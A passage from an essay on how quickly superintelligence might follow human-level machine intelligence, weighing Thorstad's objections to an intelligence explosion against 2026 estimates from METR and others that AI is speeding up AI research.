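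Most of these objections also concern a larger increase in intelligence than the step from HLMI to superintelligence. Thorstad argues against growth by several orders of magnitude, and he allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what people know. Meeting Bostrom's definition of superintelligence might take much less than a thousandfold improvement. Thorstad's case is therefore strong against infinite intelligence in eighteen months but weaker against superintelligence five or ten years after HLMI.

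The best evidence on recalcitrance so far comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks in 2026 at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, studying how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. A similar calculation that included other developers' models gave 1.4 times. METR's staff attributed perhaps 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI.

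This result shows that AI can speed up AI research before it reaches human level, which makes the first part of Bostrom's argument more believable. It is less informative about the rest. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, where models are strongest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

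Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop it from compounding. That counts somewhat against Thorstad, who expects both, but mainly after many rounds of improvement, and METR observed only about one year. Thorstad similarly objects that the philosopher David Chalmers argued for an intelligence explosion from a single early example, Alan Turing's first work on computers. Cotra's extrapolation is a conditional of the same kind as Bostrom's about Go, and its condition could fail in either direction.

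Superintelligence might also follow HLMI quickly without an intelligence explosion, because machines don't improve evenly. By 2026 they were far ahead of most people in mathematics but lagged in judgment. If that pattern lasts, a machine that matches people at most professions will already be far better than people at many of them, and to become superintelligent it will have to improve only where it is weakest. Improving in those areas could still take a long time, since nobody can easily check whether an answer in them is right.
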